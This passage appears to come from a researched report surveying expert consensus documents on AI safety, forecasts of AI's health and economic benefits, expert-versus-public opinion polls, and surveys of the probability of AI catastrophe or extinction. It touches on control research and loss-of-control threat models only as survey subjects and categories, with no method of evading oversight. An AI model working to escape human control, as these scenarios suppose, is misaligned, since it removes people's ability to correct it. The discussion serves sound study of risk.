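The Singapore Consensus lists research that could reduce such risks. More than a hundred specialists met in Singapore in April 2025 to work on it, starting from the first International AI Safety Report. Russell and Tegmark, who had worked on the 2015 agenda, also co-wrote the Consensus. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) cites it alongside a newer risk-management framework from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and the consultancy Concordia AI.

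The Consensus has three main headings:

- Assessment covers ways to measure how dangerous a system is, such as tests for dangerous capabilities, audits and forecasts of its effects.
- Development covers ways to build trustworthy systems. Researchers have to specify what a system should do, design it accordingly, and verify the result.
- Control covers monitoring systems after release and intervening when something goes wrong.

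This order is based on "defence in depth", the engineering principle that several imperfect barriers protect better than one. If the developers specify the wrong goal, testers may notice the problem before release. If the testers miss it, people who monitor the system in use may still catch it.

The 2015 agenda grouped technical research under verification, validity, security and control. The Consensus places verification and validity mostly under development and covers security in several places. Control still means that people can intervene, but the 2015 agenda dealt mainly with one system and its operators. The Consensus adds research on tracking AI systems across society and on making society better able to withstand accidents and attacks.

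The Consensus's clearest addition to the 2015 agenda is assessment. Russell and his co-authors had no general-purpose system to test in 2015, so they reasoned about what one might do. By 2025 researchers could examine such systems directly, and developers needed to know whether a particular model was safe to release. The Consensus also has a narrower scope, with no main heading for economics or law, which the 2015 agenda covered. This probably made it easier for specialists from rival countries to agree, since people can share a method for testing a model even when their governments disagree about who should be allowed to build it.

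### Ten years of the One Hundred Year Study

The One Hundred Year Study published its first report in 2016. A panel led by the computer scientist Peter Stone considered how AI might affect a typical North American city by 2030, in eight areas including transport, healthcare and entertainment. The panel saw no reason to worry that AI was an imminent threat to humanity, and thought machines with long-term goals of their own were unlikely in the near future. Like Horvitz two years earlier, it worried that excessive fear could hold back useful applications.

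For the 2021 report, the study's committee wrote 14 questions and then assembled 17 experts to answer them, according to Stanford HAI. Twelve of the questions are meant to be answered again by later panels. The questions cover the most important advances, the open challenges, the most pressing dangers, AI's effects on society, public attitudes and the future of the field. The dangers the panel identified were already present in everyday use, and included disinformation, discrimination, and too much faith in technical solutions to social problems. Stanford HAI's *The latest chapter in a 100-year study says AI's promises and perils* describes a turning point at which people had to pay attention to AI's everyday applications and its abuse.

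The November 2026 panel answered the 12 standing questions and compared the situation with 2021. According to one of Smith's takeaways, risks "once seen as pure science fiction are now emerging", and existing ethical concerns need more attention than before. The panel also found that AI was changing the lives of billions of people who had had little say in its development. Its item on cybersecurity covers both people who abuse AI and harm that powerful systems might cause themselves, so it falls under both the malicious-use and malfunction groups of the International AI Safety Report.

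Over ten years, the study moved from reassurance about distant dangers to concern about present harms, and then to concern about both. This is better evidence of a real change than a comparison of unrelated documents, because the same institution produced all three reports and has kept the main questions fixed since 2021. But the 2016 panel did not have those questions, and each panel had different members, so a change in tone may partly reflect differences in membership. The early forecast is also hard to assess because "near future" has no date.

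### How the reports handle dissent

A report with a hundred contributors cannot express everyone's view, and both official reports include a disclaimer. The International AI Safety Report does not necessarily represent the views of its chair or any individual contributor. The UN panel's members affirm "broad, but not unilateral, agreement" (by "unilateral" they presumably mean "unanimous"), and nobody is expected to endorse every point.

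The writing group for the 2026 International AI Safety Report included people who disagree strongly. Sayash Kapoor has argued that AI will transform society slowly, while David Duvenaud has warned that people could gradually lose their influence over society to AI systems. The report's introduction acknowledges that contributors "differ on some points", but it does not list those points or show who took which side.

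The report's chapters present disagreement in several ways. The report says that economists disagree about how much AI will affect jobs, and it summarises both positions. It leaves open whether AI will help cyberattackers or defenders more. It calls it "plausible" that AI progress up to 2030 will stall, continue at its recent rate or speed up dramatically.

"Plausible" is the least informative of these, because it could describe a chance of 5 per cent or 60 per cent. The writers partly made up for this in 2026 by adding forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute and four scenarios from the OECD, but the scenarios have the same weakness unless someone gives each a probability. "Uncertain" may mean that experts disagree, which more discussion might resolve, or that most of them do not know, which calls for new studies to supply the missing data.

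The UN panel sometimes explains conflicting findings too quickly. It compares American evidence that AI has reduced employment among young workers in some occupations with Danish data that show almost no effect on employment, and takes the difference as evidence that institutions matter. Institutions may well matter, but the American figure covers only workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI, so part of the gap could also come from studying different groups of workers.

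AAAI's 2025 report shows disagreement more openly. Its 17 chapters cover subjects from reasoning and robotics to ethics, safety and geopolitics. It also includes a poll of the research community, with results by topic, which is a clear improvement on the association's 2009 panel, which published no votes. The poll drew 475 responses, mostly from academics. Of those who answered, 76 per cent thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most mental tasks. On priorities, 77 per cent put designing AI systems with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits ahead of pursuing general intelligence directly.

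These percentages describe people who chose to respond, and researchers at companies may be under-represented. The result on scaling concerned "current approaches" and is not a forecast of slow progress. A respondent could doubt that scaling alone would be enough and still expect rapid progress, and developers have since made many of their gains by other means, such as further training after the initial stage and using more computing power while a model works on an answer.

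### What consensus leaves out

The most obvious omission from these reports is policy advice. The International AI Safety Report makes no specific policy recommendations, and the UN panel's mandate is to be "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive". Both describe an "evidence dilemma". Governments that act early may lock in measures that do not work, but if they wait for conclusive evidence, harm may come first. The International AI Safety Report does not specify how much evidence should be enough to act.

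The UN panel sometimes goes beyond its mandate. It writes that agentic AI "demands action" and that companies need legal incentives to develop safer systems. At the launch, UN Secretary-General António Guterres went further and told governments "do not wait" (UN News, 2026). This was his own political message, not one the panel had endorsed, but readers of the news coverage could easily miss the difference.

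The catalogues also lack a common scale. The International AI Safety Report lists online scams, which are already well documented, alongside loss of control, for which much of the evidence comes from laboratory studies and theoretical argument. It explains how strong the evidence is for each risk but does not rank the risks by probability or expected damage. Contributors would probably find it much harder to agree on a ranking than on a list. The report also has no separate section on military AI, although the One Hundred Year Study's 2026 panel made the subject one of its 12 takeaways.

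### How far the reports lag behind AI systems

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses evidence published before December 2025, so its newest evidence was about two months old when it appeared and is a year old now. Its writers estimated that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that would take a person about half an hour. The UN panel cites a study in which the length of software tasks that leading systems can complete doubled every four to seven months. If d is the doubling time in months, the length grows over a year by a factor of

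2^(12/d)

The factor is about 3.3 with d = 7 and 8 with d = 4, so on that trend half an hour would have become about 1.6 to 4 hours within a year of the cut-off. This calculation is rough, because the trend may have changed and programming is not typical of all work. But it shows that even a careful report can describe systems much weaker than those in use when people read it.

The UN panel gives a similar warning about its own evidence. On one set of AI research tasks, AI agents outperformed human researchers on tasks of up to two hours but succeeded less often on eight-hour tasks. Because the systems had improved since those tests, the panel treats the results as a minimum.

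The delay is much longer for the One Hundred Year Study. Its 2021 report appeared more than a year before ChatGPT, and the next came out in November 2026. The study's newest assessment therefore predated general-purpose chatbots for most of the time they were spreading around the world. The latest panel warns that its report "will be out of date by the time you read it".

Authors can shorten the delay by publishing more often. Bengio's team issued "key updates" between its two editions, including one on risk management and technical safeguards, according to AAP's *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released*. The United Nations panel plans thematic briefs during the year. Such publications help most with capabilities, which researchers can test within days of a model's release, and less with effects on people. For example, researchers need several years to find out whether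 using an AI companion for that long makes someone lonelier, and by then the companion will run on a different model.

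## What benefits do experts expect?

The consensus reports mostly list dangers, so readers have to look elsewhere for the benefits specialists hope for. For years, other sources argued for these benefits without quantifying them. In 2015, Russell and colleagues reasoned that everything civilisation has is a product of human intelligence, which AI may magnify. They wrote that nobody can predict what people would then achieve, but that an end to disease and poverty was "not unfathomable".

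This argument shows that the benefits are possible, but Russell and colleagues don't give a date or a probability, as a forecast would. It also shows that civilisation needed intelligence, but not that more intelligence would be enough to end a disease. Doctors may know how to cure an illness and still have no clinic in which to treat it. These gaps mattered little in 2015, because the agenda only had to justify a modest research budget. A government needs figures to decide how long to delay a useful system for safety tests.

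The 2015 agenda comes closest to giving a figure for benefits when it discusses driverless cars. Russell and colleagues wrote that if these cars halved the roughly 40,000 annual road deaths in the United States, their makers might receive 20,000 lawsuits instead of 20,000 thank-you notes. The halving is only an assumption used to introduce a question about liability.

According to LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), the median expert expected AI-discovered drugs to make up 5 per cent of sales of recently approved American drugs in 2030 and 25 per cent in 2040. For 2040, superforecasters expected 45 per cent and the public 15 per cent. The more cautious forecasters pointed out that approval usually takes over ten years. Experts also gave AI a 10 per cent chance by 2027, and a 60 per cent chance by 2040, of solving or substantially helping to solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous problems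 in mathematics. Many of the doubtful forecasters thought the early dates were almost impossible because the prize's rules require at least two years between the publication of a solution and the award.

Neither question measures how much better off people will be. For example, a drug discovered with AI may sell well but work no better than the one it replaces.

### Health and wealth in LEAP's tenth wave

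Between 16 June and 7 July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked the LEAP panel to forecast deaths from disease, life expectancy, economic growth, the value users place on AI, and life satisfaction under different speeds of AI progress up to 2030. The institute describes AI in the slow scenario as a capable assistant to human workers, and in the rapid scenario as matching or surpassing the best humans across mental and physical tasks. Both scenarios include capable AI, so the difference between their forecasts reflects the expected effect of faster AI progress. It does not measure the total benefit of AI or how likely rapid progress is.

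The disease question covered tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria, which together killed about 2.5 million people in 2023. The median expert expects 1.65 million deaths in 2050 if progress is slow, a fall of 34 per cent, and 500,000 if it is rapid, a fall of 80 per cent. Superforecasters and the public also expect deaths to fall in both cases, and to fall further with rapid progress, but their two forecasts are closer together.

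Many forecasters doubted that treatments discovered by AI would do much to reduce these deaths in the near term. They blamed the deaths on poverty and inadequate health systems, which is the gap in the 2015 argument. Several others thought AI could save lives by making poor countries richer, but this is in some tension with the panel's growth forecasts. If AI progresses rapidly, the median expert expects advanced economies to grow by 5 per cent in 2050, against about 2 per cent a year recently, but emerging and developing economies to stay close to 6 per cent, about their average in the 2000s. Steady growth of 6 per cent would still lift many people out of poverty, but less of that improvement would be due to AI.

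The median expert expects life expectancy in the United States, now 79 years, to be 85 in 2100 if progress is slow and 95 if it is rapid. These figures use the "period" measure, which is how long a newborn would live on average if the death rate for each age group stayed at that year's level.

The ten-year difference between slow and rapid AI progress is large, but the forecasts look more modest when compared with past gains. American life expectancy rose by about 13 years between 1946 and 2023, a period as long as the one the forecasts cover, from 2023 to 2100. Experts expect slow AI progress to bring less than half of that earlier gain, and rapid progress to bring only about three years more than it. Some forecasters noted that Monaco and San Marino already have much higher life expectancy, so the United States could gain years just by catching up. Many expected richer Americans to benefit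 most, while optimists thought AI would reduce the main causes of death for everyone.

To measure value that growth statistics may miss, the institute asked about "willingness to accept", the payment a person would require to give up a technology for a set period. Panel members forecast the average among American adults who use chatbots. The median expert and the median superforecaster both forecast about 450 dollars a month in 2026 (5,400 dollars a year) and 1,500 dollars a month in 2030 if progress is rapid. In experiments from 2019, people wanted 17,530 dollars to give up search engines for a year and 8,414 dollars to give up email, but the methods differ too much for a direct comparison.

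Forecasters warned that a small group of heavy users dominates the average. Suppose nine people would give up their chatbot for 50 dollars a month and the tenth would want 4,050:

(9 × 50 + 4,050) / 10 = 450

The average is 450 dollars, although nine of the ten would accept far less. A high payment also doesn't always mean a better life. A programmer might demand a large sum to give up her AI tools because her colleagues would keep theirs and overtake her.

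### Why happiness may lag behind

The panel expects average life satisfaction to rise only slightly by 2040. On the Cantril ladder, where people rate their lives from 0 to 10, the world average was 5.44 in 2025 and has barely moved in more than a decade. Most median forecasts for 2040 are between about 5.5 and 5.6, whether AI progress is slow or rapid, and no group's median exceeds 6.1 in any scenario.

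Forecasters mostly reasoned from the historical record. The financial crisis of 2008, the Covid-19 pandemic and the recent inflation hardly changed the global satisfaction score, so they saw little reason to expect that AI would. Those who expected flat or falling satisfaction added that the new wealth would not reach most people, and that AI could cause a "crisis in human purpose". Russell and colleagues wrote in 2015 that unemployment is not the same as leisure and has deep links with unhappiness and isolation, and they asked which policies could break those links.

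Relationships may be another reason. In LEAP's eighth wave, reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), 68.4 per cent of experts expected AI to make people worse at forming meaningful relationships. So did 66.7 per cent of the public and 50.9 per cent of superforecasters.

The institute summed up the tenth wave as "health and wealth without happiness", which oversimplifies the forecasts a little. The happiness forecasts stop at 2040, while the main health and growth forecasts are for 2050 and 2100, so part of the contrast may come from the dates. The ladder also measures some of the gains poorly. It records the average answer of people who are alive, so a million fewer deaths a year would hardly affect it. And because the top of the ladder stands for the best life a person can imagine, people may raise their standards as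 conditions improve and keep giving the same score. A flat forecast for these survey answers is therefore compatible with real improvements in people's lives.

### The gap between specialists and the public

*How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) compares two surveys that the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, ran between August and October 2024. Both groups answered the same question about AI's impact on the United States over the next 20 years. Among experts, 56 per cent expected a very or somewhat positive impact, against 17 per cent of the public. Among the public, 35 per cent expected a negative impact, 33 per cent chose "equally positive and negative", and 16 per cent were not sure.

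The gap between experts and the public varies widely by subject. For medical care, where the public was most hopeful, 84 per cent of experts and 44 per cent of the public expected a positive effect. For how people do their jobs, the figures were 73 and 23 per cent. The groups nearly agreed about elections, where 11 per cent of experts and 9 per cent of the public expected a positive effect, and 61 per cent of experts expected harm. Pew found the same contrast between output and happiness as LEAP's tenth wave. Among experts, 73 per cent thought it extremely or very likely that AI would make people more productive, and 22 per cent said the same about making them happier. The public's figures were 17 and 6 per cent.

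Self-interest may explain part of the gap, but it is unlikely to explain all of it. Pew found that 76 per cent of experts expected the growing use of AI to benefit them personally, compared with 24 per cent of the public. But in LEAP's eighth wave, superforecasters were more optimistic than the experts, even though as a group they have no career in AI to protect.

Another explanation is that the groups weigh the same considerations differently. Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2025), in *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, asked 119 academic AI experts and 1,110 members of the public to rate short scenarios, such as AI creating many jobs or regarding humans as a threat. Each person rated 15 of the 71 scenarios for likelihood, risk, benefit and overall value. Experts saw more benefit and less risk. A simplified version of the analysis treats overall value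 as

value = a + b × benefit − c × risk

where b and c show how strongly each rating counts. Relative to b, c was smaller for the experts. An expert and a layperson who agreed on how risky and how useful a system was could therefore still disagree about whether it was a good thing. If so, better information about AI would narrow the gap but not close it.

*Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (Loakman and Lin, 2026), a newer comparison, found much less optimism among specialists. Of the AI practitioners surveyed, 33 per cent had a favourable view of AI's long-term effect on society and 51 per cent had a negative one. Among the public, 10 per cent had a favourable view and 77 per cent a negative one. Loakman and Lin call the result for practitioners "concerning" and suggest that some may stay in the field to steer it in a better direction. The table compares their survey with Pew's and LEAP's eighth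 wave.

| | McClain and colleagues | Loakman and Lin | Forecasting Research Institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of answers | August–October 2024 | 2025 | April–May 2026 |
| Specialists expecting a positive effect | 56% | 33% | 57.5% |
| Public expecting a positive effect | 17% | 10% | 42.0% |
| Subject and period | United States, 20 years | Society, about 10 years | United States, 20 years |
| Source of specialists | Authors and speakers at 21 conferences | University email lists, social media, industry contacts | Panel chosen by the organisers |

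Chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference between 56 and 33 per cent. Loakman and Lin had only 76 practitioners. For a random sample of n people in which a share p gives some answer, the usual margin of error is

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

With p = 0.33 and n = 76, the margin of error is about 11 percentage points, less than half of the difference between the two surveys. But the 76 were not a random sample, and where they came from probably matters more than how many there were. Most lived in Europe and had heard of the survey through a British university, social media or personal contacts. Pew's experts all lived in the United States, and many of the 21 conferences it drew them from were business events. Pew emailed 7,933 people and received 1,013 usable responses, or 13 per cent, so it may also have missed a particular kind of expert. In Pew's survey, 63 per cent of male experts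 but only 36 per cent of female experts expected a positive impact, so a sample with equal numbers of each would have come out near 50 per cent.

The questions were also worded differently. Pew's respondents could choose "equally positive and negative" or "not sure". Loakman and Lin used a five-point scale with labels only at the ends, and asked how people "perceive the impact of AI on society to change long-term". Someone who thinks AI does great harm now and will do slightly less in ten years could answer at either end. The shorter period may also have lowered the score, if people expect the disruption to come before the gains.

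Pew's figure for the public is the most reliable of the three, despite Loakman and Lin's criticism of its standing panel, because Pew recruits panel members from randomly chosen addresses and weights their answers to match the population. However, only about 3 per cent of the people originally approached end up in the results. Loakman and Lin found many of their public respondents on Reddit and a survey-exchange site, and 30 per cent of them worked in technology. LEAP's much higher figure of 42 per cent may reflect a change of opinion since 2024, but its public members also tend to be unusually engaged participants from earlier studies. Specialists are more hopeful than the public in all three surveys, but the gap ranges from about 16 to 39 percentage points and depends heavily on who answers.

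### Benefits in reports about risk

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* spends about fifty pages on individual risks but covers benefits in only one short paragraph of its executive summary, which mentions useful applications in healthcare, research and education and adds that their spread around the world is very uneven. The first edition, Bengio's *International AI Safety Report* (2025), states that it "does not aim to comprehensively assess" AI's effects on society, including the potential benefits.

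The report covers risks more than benefits largely because governments commissioned it to understand the risks, and a report with that purpose does not need a chapter on benefits. But Bengio wrote in 2025 that policymakers will often have to weigh potential benefits against risks with little scientific evidence, and his report helps them assess only the risks.

This can mislead readers in two ways. Someone who reads only the list of risks gets no sense of what people would lose through delay, which was Horvitz's worry about hospitals in 2014. The writers also don't give claims about benefits the scrutiny they give to risks. In a foreword to the 2025 edition, the French and British ministers responsible for AI called it "the defining opportunity of our generation" and promised growth and better public services, without assessing the evidence. The 2026 summary argues that good risk management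 helps people enjoy the benefits, because accidents and misuse destroy trust and slow adoption. This is plausible, but it leaves out cases in which a safety measure both prevents harm and holds back a useful product.

ESPAI puts gains and losses on one scale by asking how good or bad the long-run outcome will be. LEAP's ninth and tenth waves allow a more detailed comparison, because the same panel considered dangers and benefits under the same two scenarios. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, moving from slow to rapid progress raises the median expert's probability of an AI-related catastrophe by 2100 from 2 to 10 per cent. A catastrophe here means the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years, or at least 800 million people in a population of 8 billion. Multiplying the extra probability by that number gives the expected deaths:

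(0.10 − 0.02) × 800 million = 64 million

On the other side, rapid progress prevents 1.15 million deaths from the three diseases in 2050, or 57.5 million over fifty years if that number held. The two results are so close that what the calculation omits could change which is larger. It leaves out longer lives and greater wealth, as well as catastrophes that kill far more than a tenth of humanity. It also treats median answers as averages.

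The benefit forecasts barely reflect the risk of catastrophe, because they are median estimates, and a small chance of a terrible outcome hardly changes a median. An expert who sees a 10 per cent chance of disaster can still give 95 years as the median estimate for life expectancy.

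## How likely do experts think a catastrophe is?

Several surveys ask directly how likely a catastrophe is, and the median answers range from 2 to about 50 per cent. Much of the spread comes from who answered and how each question defined catastrophe.

### Four groups in 2012 and 2013

Müller and Bostrom approached 549 people, and 170 of them (31 per cent) replied. Of those who replied, 72 had attended two meetings on artificial general intelligence in Oxford, 43 had attended a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, 26 belonged to the Greek association for AI, and 29 were among the 100 most-cited authors in the field. The response rate ranged from 10 per cent in the Greek association to 65 per cent among the Oxford participants.

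The questionnaire defined high-level machine intelligence as a machine that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. This is a lower bar than ESPAI's, which requires machines to beat people at every task. Respondents had to assume that such a machine would exist one day, then divide 100 per cent among five long-run effects on humanity. On average they gave:

- 24 per cent to "extremely good"
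- 28 per cent to "on balance good"
- 17 per cent to "more or less neutral"
- 13 per cent to "on balance bad"
- 18 per cent to "extremely bad", which the questionnaire explained as an existential catastrophe

The last two add up to 31 per cent, or nearly one chance in three of a bad result. But the groups disagreed about the worst outcome. The Oxford participants gave it 24 per cent, the philosophy conference 18, the most-cited authors 8 and the Greek association 6. The Oxford participants also supplied 42 per cent of all replies, which pulled the overall figure up. If each group counted equally, the average would be

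(24 + 18 + 8 + 6) / 4 = 14

People who attend a meeting on human-level AI probably take the prospect more seriously than most AI researchers do. The 8 per cent figure from the most-cited authors is a better guide to opinion in the field at the time, though it comes from 29 people.

### What ESPAI respondents expect in the long run

ESPAI reuses the five outcomes and the assumption that high-level machine intelligence will exist. It asks "How positive or negative do you expect the overall impact of this to be" for humanity in the long run. The five probabilities must again add up to 100 per cent. It gives rapid growth in human flourishing as an example of the best outcome and human extinction as an example of the worst.

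Researchers' median estimate of the probability of an extremely bad outcome was 5 per cent in the 2016, 2022 and 2023 surveys. Their median estimate for an extremely good outcome fell from 20 per cent in 2016 to 10 per cent in both later surveys.

Other measures of the worst case fell between 2022, when 559 people answered this question, and 2023, when 2,704 did. The mean probability of an extremely bad outcome dropped from 14 to 9 per cent, and the share of respondents who put it at 10 per cent or more dropped from 48 to 38 per cent. Over the same period, the expected date of high-level machine intelligence moved 13 years earlier. So researchers as a group can expect powerful AI sooner without considering it more dangerous.

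Experts are often both hopeful and fearful about advanced AI. According to Grace and colleagues, 68 per cent of the 2023 respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones. Of these net optimists, 48 per cent still gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5 per cent chance. Of the net pessimists, 59 per cent gave an extremely good outcome at least a 5 per cent chance. For example, someone who assigned 30, 35, 20, 10 and 5 per cent to the five outcomes, from best to worst, would be a net optimist who accepts a one-in-twenty chance of something like extinction.

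Surveys that only measure whether people are optimistic are therefore easy to misread. A University College London (UCL) team surveyed 4,260 AI researchers in the summer of 2024. Tech Brew (2025) reported that 54 per cent saw more benefits than risks, 33 per cent saw about as many of each, and 9 per cent saw more risks. A researcher in the 54 per cent could hold the views in the example above.

### The extinction questions

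In 2022 AI Impacts added questions about extinction itself, and in 2023 it used three versions. Each respondent saw one of them at random:

- The general version asked for the probability of "future AI advances causing human extinction" or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of the species. The median of 1,321 answers was 5 per cent.
- The loss-of-control version asked about the same result, but only if its cause was "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". The median of 661 answers was 10 per cent.
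- The version with a deadline repeated the general question but limited it to the next 100 years. The median of 655 answers was 5 per cent.

All three questions combine extinction with permanent loss of power. A respondent who expects humanity to survive comfortably under machines it can no longer overrule should count that as disempowerment. The usual headline, "Five per cent chance of extinction", is therefore wrong, because an unknown part of the 5 per cent covers outcomes in which humanity survives.

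The medians also seem inconsistent. Extinction through loss of control is only one way AI could cause extinction, so it can't be more likely than extinction through AI in general, yet its median is twice as high. No respondent contradicted themselves, because nobody answered both versions, and the difference between the groups is smaller than it looks. In the general version, 47 per cent of respondents gave a probability of 10 per cent or more, compared with 51 per cent in the loss-of-control version. Because most people answer such questions in round numbers, this difference of four percentage points was enough to move the median from 5 to 10 per cent.

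Naming a cause may still have made the danger easier to imagine and raised some answers. For the version with a deadline, the share giving 10 per cent or more was 41 per cent. Together with the 38 per cent from the five-outcome question, these figures are the source of the often-quoted statement that between 38 and 51 per cent of researchers see at least a 10 per cent chance of an outcome as bad as extinction. (Grace and colleagues write "greater than 10%" in one place. But if 51 per cent had answered more than 10, the median would have been above 10 as well.)

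Comparing the means raises another doubt. The general extinction question has a mean of 16.2 per cent, against 9 per cent for an extremely bad outcome in the five-outcome question. One would expect the reverse, because respondents to the five-outcome question are told to assume that high-level machine intelligence arrives, while the extinction question allows for the possibility that it never does. The answer format is a likely reason. People who have to divide 100 per cent among five outcomes see four alternatives to disaster and have to leave room for them, while people asked only for the probability of extinction see no alternatives listed. If so, the format alone changes the mean by several points.

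Other surveys of researchers gave results of the same order, but used different questions. Grace and colleagues cite a 2019 survey of 524 authors from two leading machine-learning conferences, in which the median probability given to an extremely bad outcome was 2 per cent. In 2022, 36 per cent of 327 researchers in computational linguistics agreed it was "plausible" that decisions by AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. The 36 per cent is the share of researchers who agreed, not the probability they gave to such a catastrophe.

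### Catastrophes in LEAP's ninth wave

The ninth LEAP wave, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026, avoided some of these ambiguities by defining its events in numbers. It defined a catastrophe as the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years. This includes a pandemic that kills a billion people, which ESPAI's extinction questions leave out, but not a loss of human power without deaths, which they include.

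The median expert's probabilities of such a catastrophe related to AI depend heavily on how fast AI progresses up to 2030:

| By the end of | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

The Forecasting Research Institute describes this as a roughly fivefold increase in risk. That is right for 2050 and 2100, but the increase for 2030 is about twelvefold. Optimists and pessimists both wrote that fast progress is more dangerous because governments and society have less time to adapt.

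Neither column is the expert's overall probability, which also depends on how likely rapid progress is. Suppose there were only these two scenarios and someone thought rapid progress had a one-in-four chance. Their overall probability of a catastrophe by 2100 would be

0.25 × 10% + 0.75 × 2% = 4%

The panel also forecast catastrophes of this size from any cause, including nuclear war and natural pandemics. The median expert put the chance of one by 2100 at 15 per cent if AI progress is rapid. The institute calculated AI's share of each respondent's total risk, and the median share was 67 per cent with rapid progress and about 30 per cent with slow progress. The experts disagreed partly about what to count as AI risk. Those with high shares argued that AI is becoming so involved in every possible cause of disaster that a catastrophe without it is hard to imagine. Those with low shares regarded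 the other causes as large risks in their own right. If an engineered virus killed a billion people and its makers had used an AI system to plan part of the work, the two groups might classify the event differently.

The panel considers smaller disasters much more likely. The median expert gave a 62 per cent chance that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or cause 100 billion dollars of damage by the end of 2050. The median superforecaster gave 70 per cent and the median member of the public 35 per cent. Assuming such an event happens, experts and superforecasters gave a 25 per cent chance that it comes by 2031 and a 50 per cent chance that it comes by 2035. They most often expected it to come from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure and from cyberattacks, followed by military systems.

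The superforecasters' 70 per cent is far higher than the median of 0.38 per cent they gave AI-caused extinction by 2100 in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, but the two answers are compatible because the events are very different. Together they suggest that superforecasters expect AI to cause serious accidents but doubt that an accident will grow until it threatens everyone. In their written reasons in the ninth wave, some forecasters thought that early disasters would act as warnings and lead governments to impose protective rules before anything could kill a tenth of humanity.

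The wave also covered harms that don't depend on a single disaster. The Economist Intelligence Unit currently classes two of the world's ten largest economies, China and Russia, as authoritarian. The median expert expects little change by 2040 overall, but sees a roughly 25 per cent chance that at least two more will join them if AI progress is rapid. Americans reported nearly 21 billion dollars in cybercrime losses to the FBI in 2025. The median expert expects 46 billion in 2031 if AI progress is slow and 70 billion if it is rapid. Losses had already doubled between 2022 and 2025, so they would probably keep growing in either scenario.

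Experts and superforecasters gave a 50 per cent chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The forecast remains unresolved because it covered only first releases, and both models were already public.

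### Estimates from people who work on the danger

People who work full time on AI safety give much higher estimates. At a meeting of leaders in the field in February 2026, 59 participants agreed to publish their answers to a short survey. Their median probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25 per cent, and the mean 34 per cent. The question covered any cause, not just AI, though most of these people work on AI.

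The result shows what the people who set priorities in AI safety believe, which helps explain their decisions, but it doesn't represent AI researchers in general. Someone who puts the risk at 25 per cent has a much stronger reason to make a career of reducing it than someone who puts it at 1 per cent, so a high median was likely from the start. The participants may also know more about the subject than most researchers do, and the survey can't separate the effects of knowledge and selection. Those who kept their answers private may have had different views from those who shared them.

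An interested audience can give still higher answers without any special expertise. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports on people who attended a discussion at Harvard University. They answered an adapted version of ESPAI's general extinction question by choosing a range instead of writing a number. Before the event, the median answer was "40–60%" and the mean was 50.5 per cent. Part of the difference from ESPAI's 5 per cent comes from the wording, because the adapted question added a remark in brackets about "unimpeded" progress, but most of it probably comes from who chose to attend.

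In September 2026 several well-known researchers gave personal estimates after an Anthropic employee publicly warned of human extinction. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, quotes Paul Christiano, a co-author of the 2016 paper on accidents, who saw a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects three numbers:

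- Evan Hubinger, head of alignment at Anthropic, gave more than 10 per cent for extinction within ten years.
- Geoffrey Irving, who used to work at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, gave about 50 per cent and named no period.
- Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly gave 70 per cent within three years, on the condition that governments do not regulate AI and developers do not slow down together.

Averaging these estimates would be a mistake. Williams's number assumes a world without any countermeasures, and he could give a far lower one for the world he expects. The three also chose to speak during a public controversy and don't represent their companies. But their estimates are evidence that some people who see unreleased systems are alarmed, and the large surveys can't isolate that group. Hubinger's and Williams's estimates also cover ten years or less, a much shorter period than most of the surveys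 use, so they can be checked against events sooner.

Some surveys don't ask respondents for a probability. *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, which summarises the Institute for Security and Technology's 2026 survey of national security practitioners, reports that 61 per cent judged that the probability of an AI-induced catastrophe had reached or passed their own limit for continuing to push for American leadership in AI. Respondents compared their estimate with their limit without stating either. Someone with a limit of 1 per cent and an estimate of 2 per cent would be part of the 61 per cent, while someone with a limit of 30 per cent and an estimate of 20 per cent would not, despite thinking a catastrophe ten times as likely.

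| Survey | Who answered | Event | Period | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | 170 people in four groups | Extremely bad effect of high-level machine intelligence | Long run | – | 18% |
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | 2,704 AI researchers | Extremely bad effect of high-level machine intelligence | Long run | 5% | 9% |
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | 1,321 AI researchers | Extinction or severe disempowerment through AI | No limit | 5% | 16.2% |
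| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | LEAP experts | AI-related death of over 10% of humanity | By 2100 | 2% (slow) or 10% (rapid) | – |
| Safety leaders, 2026 | 59 participants at a meeting | Extinction or permanent disempowerment | Before 2100 | 25% | 34% |

### Does the question presuppose the danger?

Tom Dietterich, the former AAAI president who received one of the 2015 safety grants, objects that ESPAI's questions assume the danger they are meant to measure. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* makes the same complaint. It also describes the influence of effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible and increasingly focuses on AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Its critics say this focus distracts from discrimination, lost privacy and other harms that AI already causes. Open Philanthropy, a funder with close ties to the movement,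 helped pay for the 2022 and 2023 surveys.

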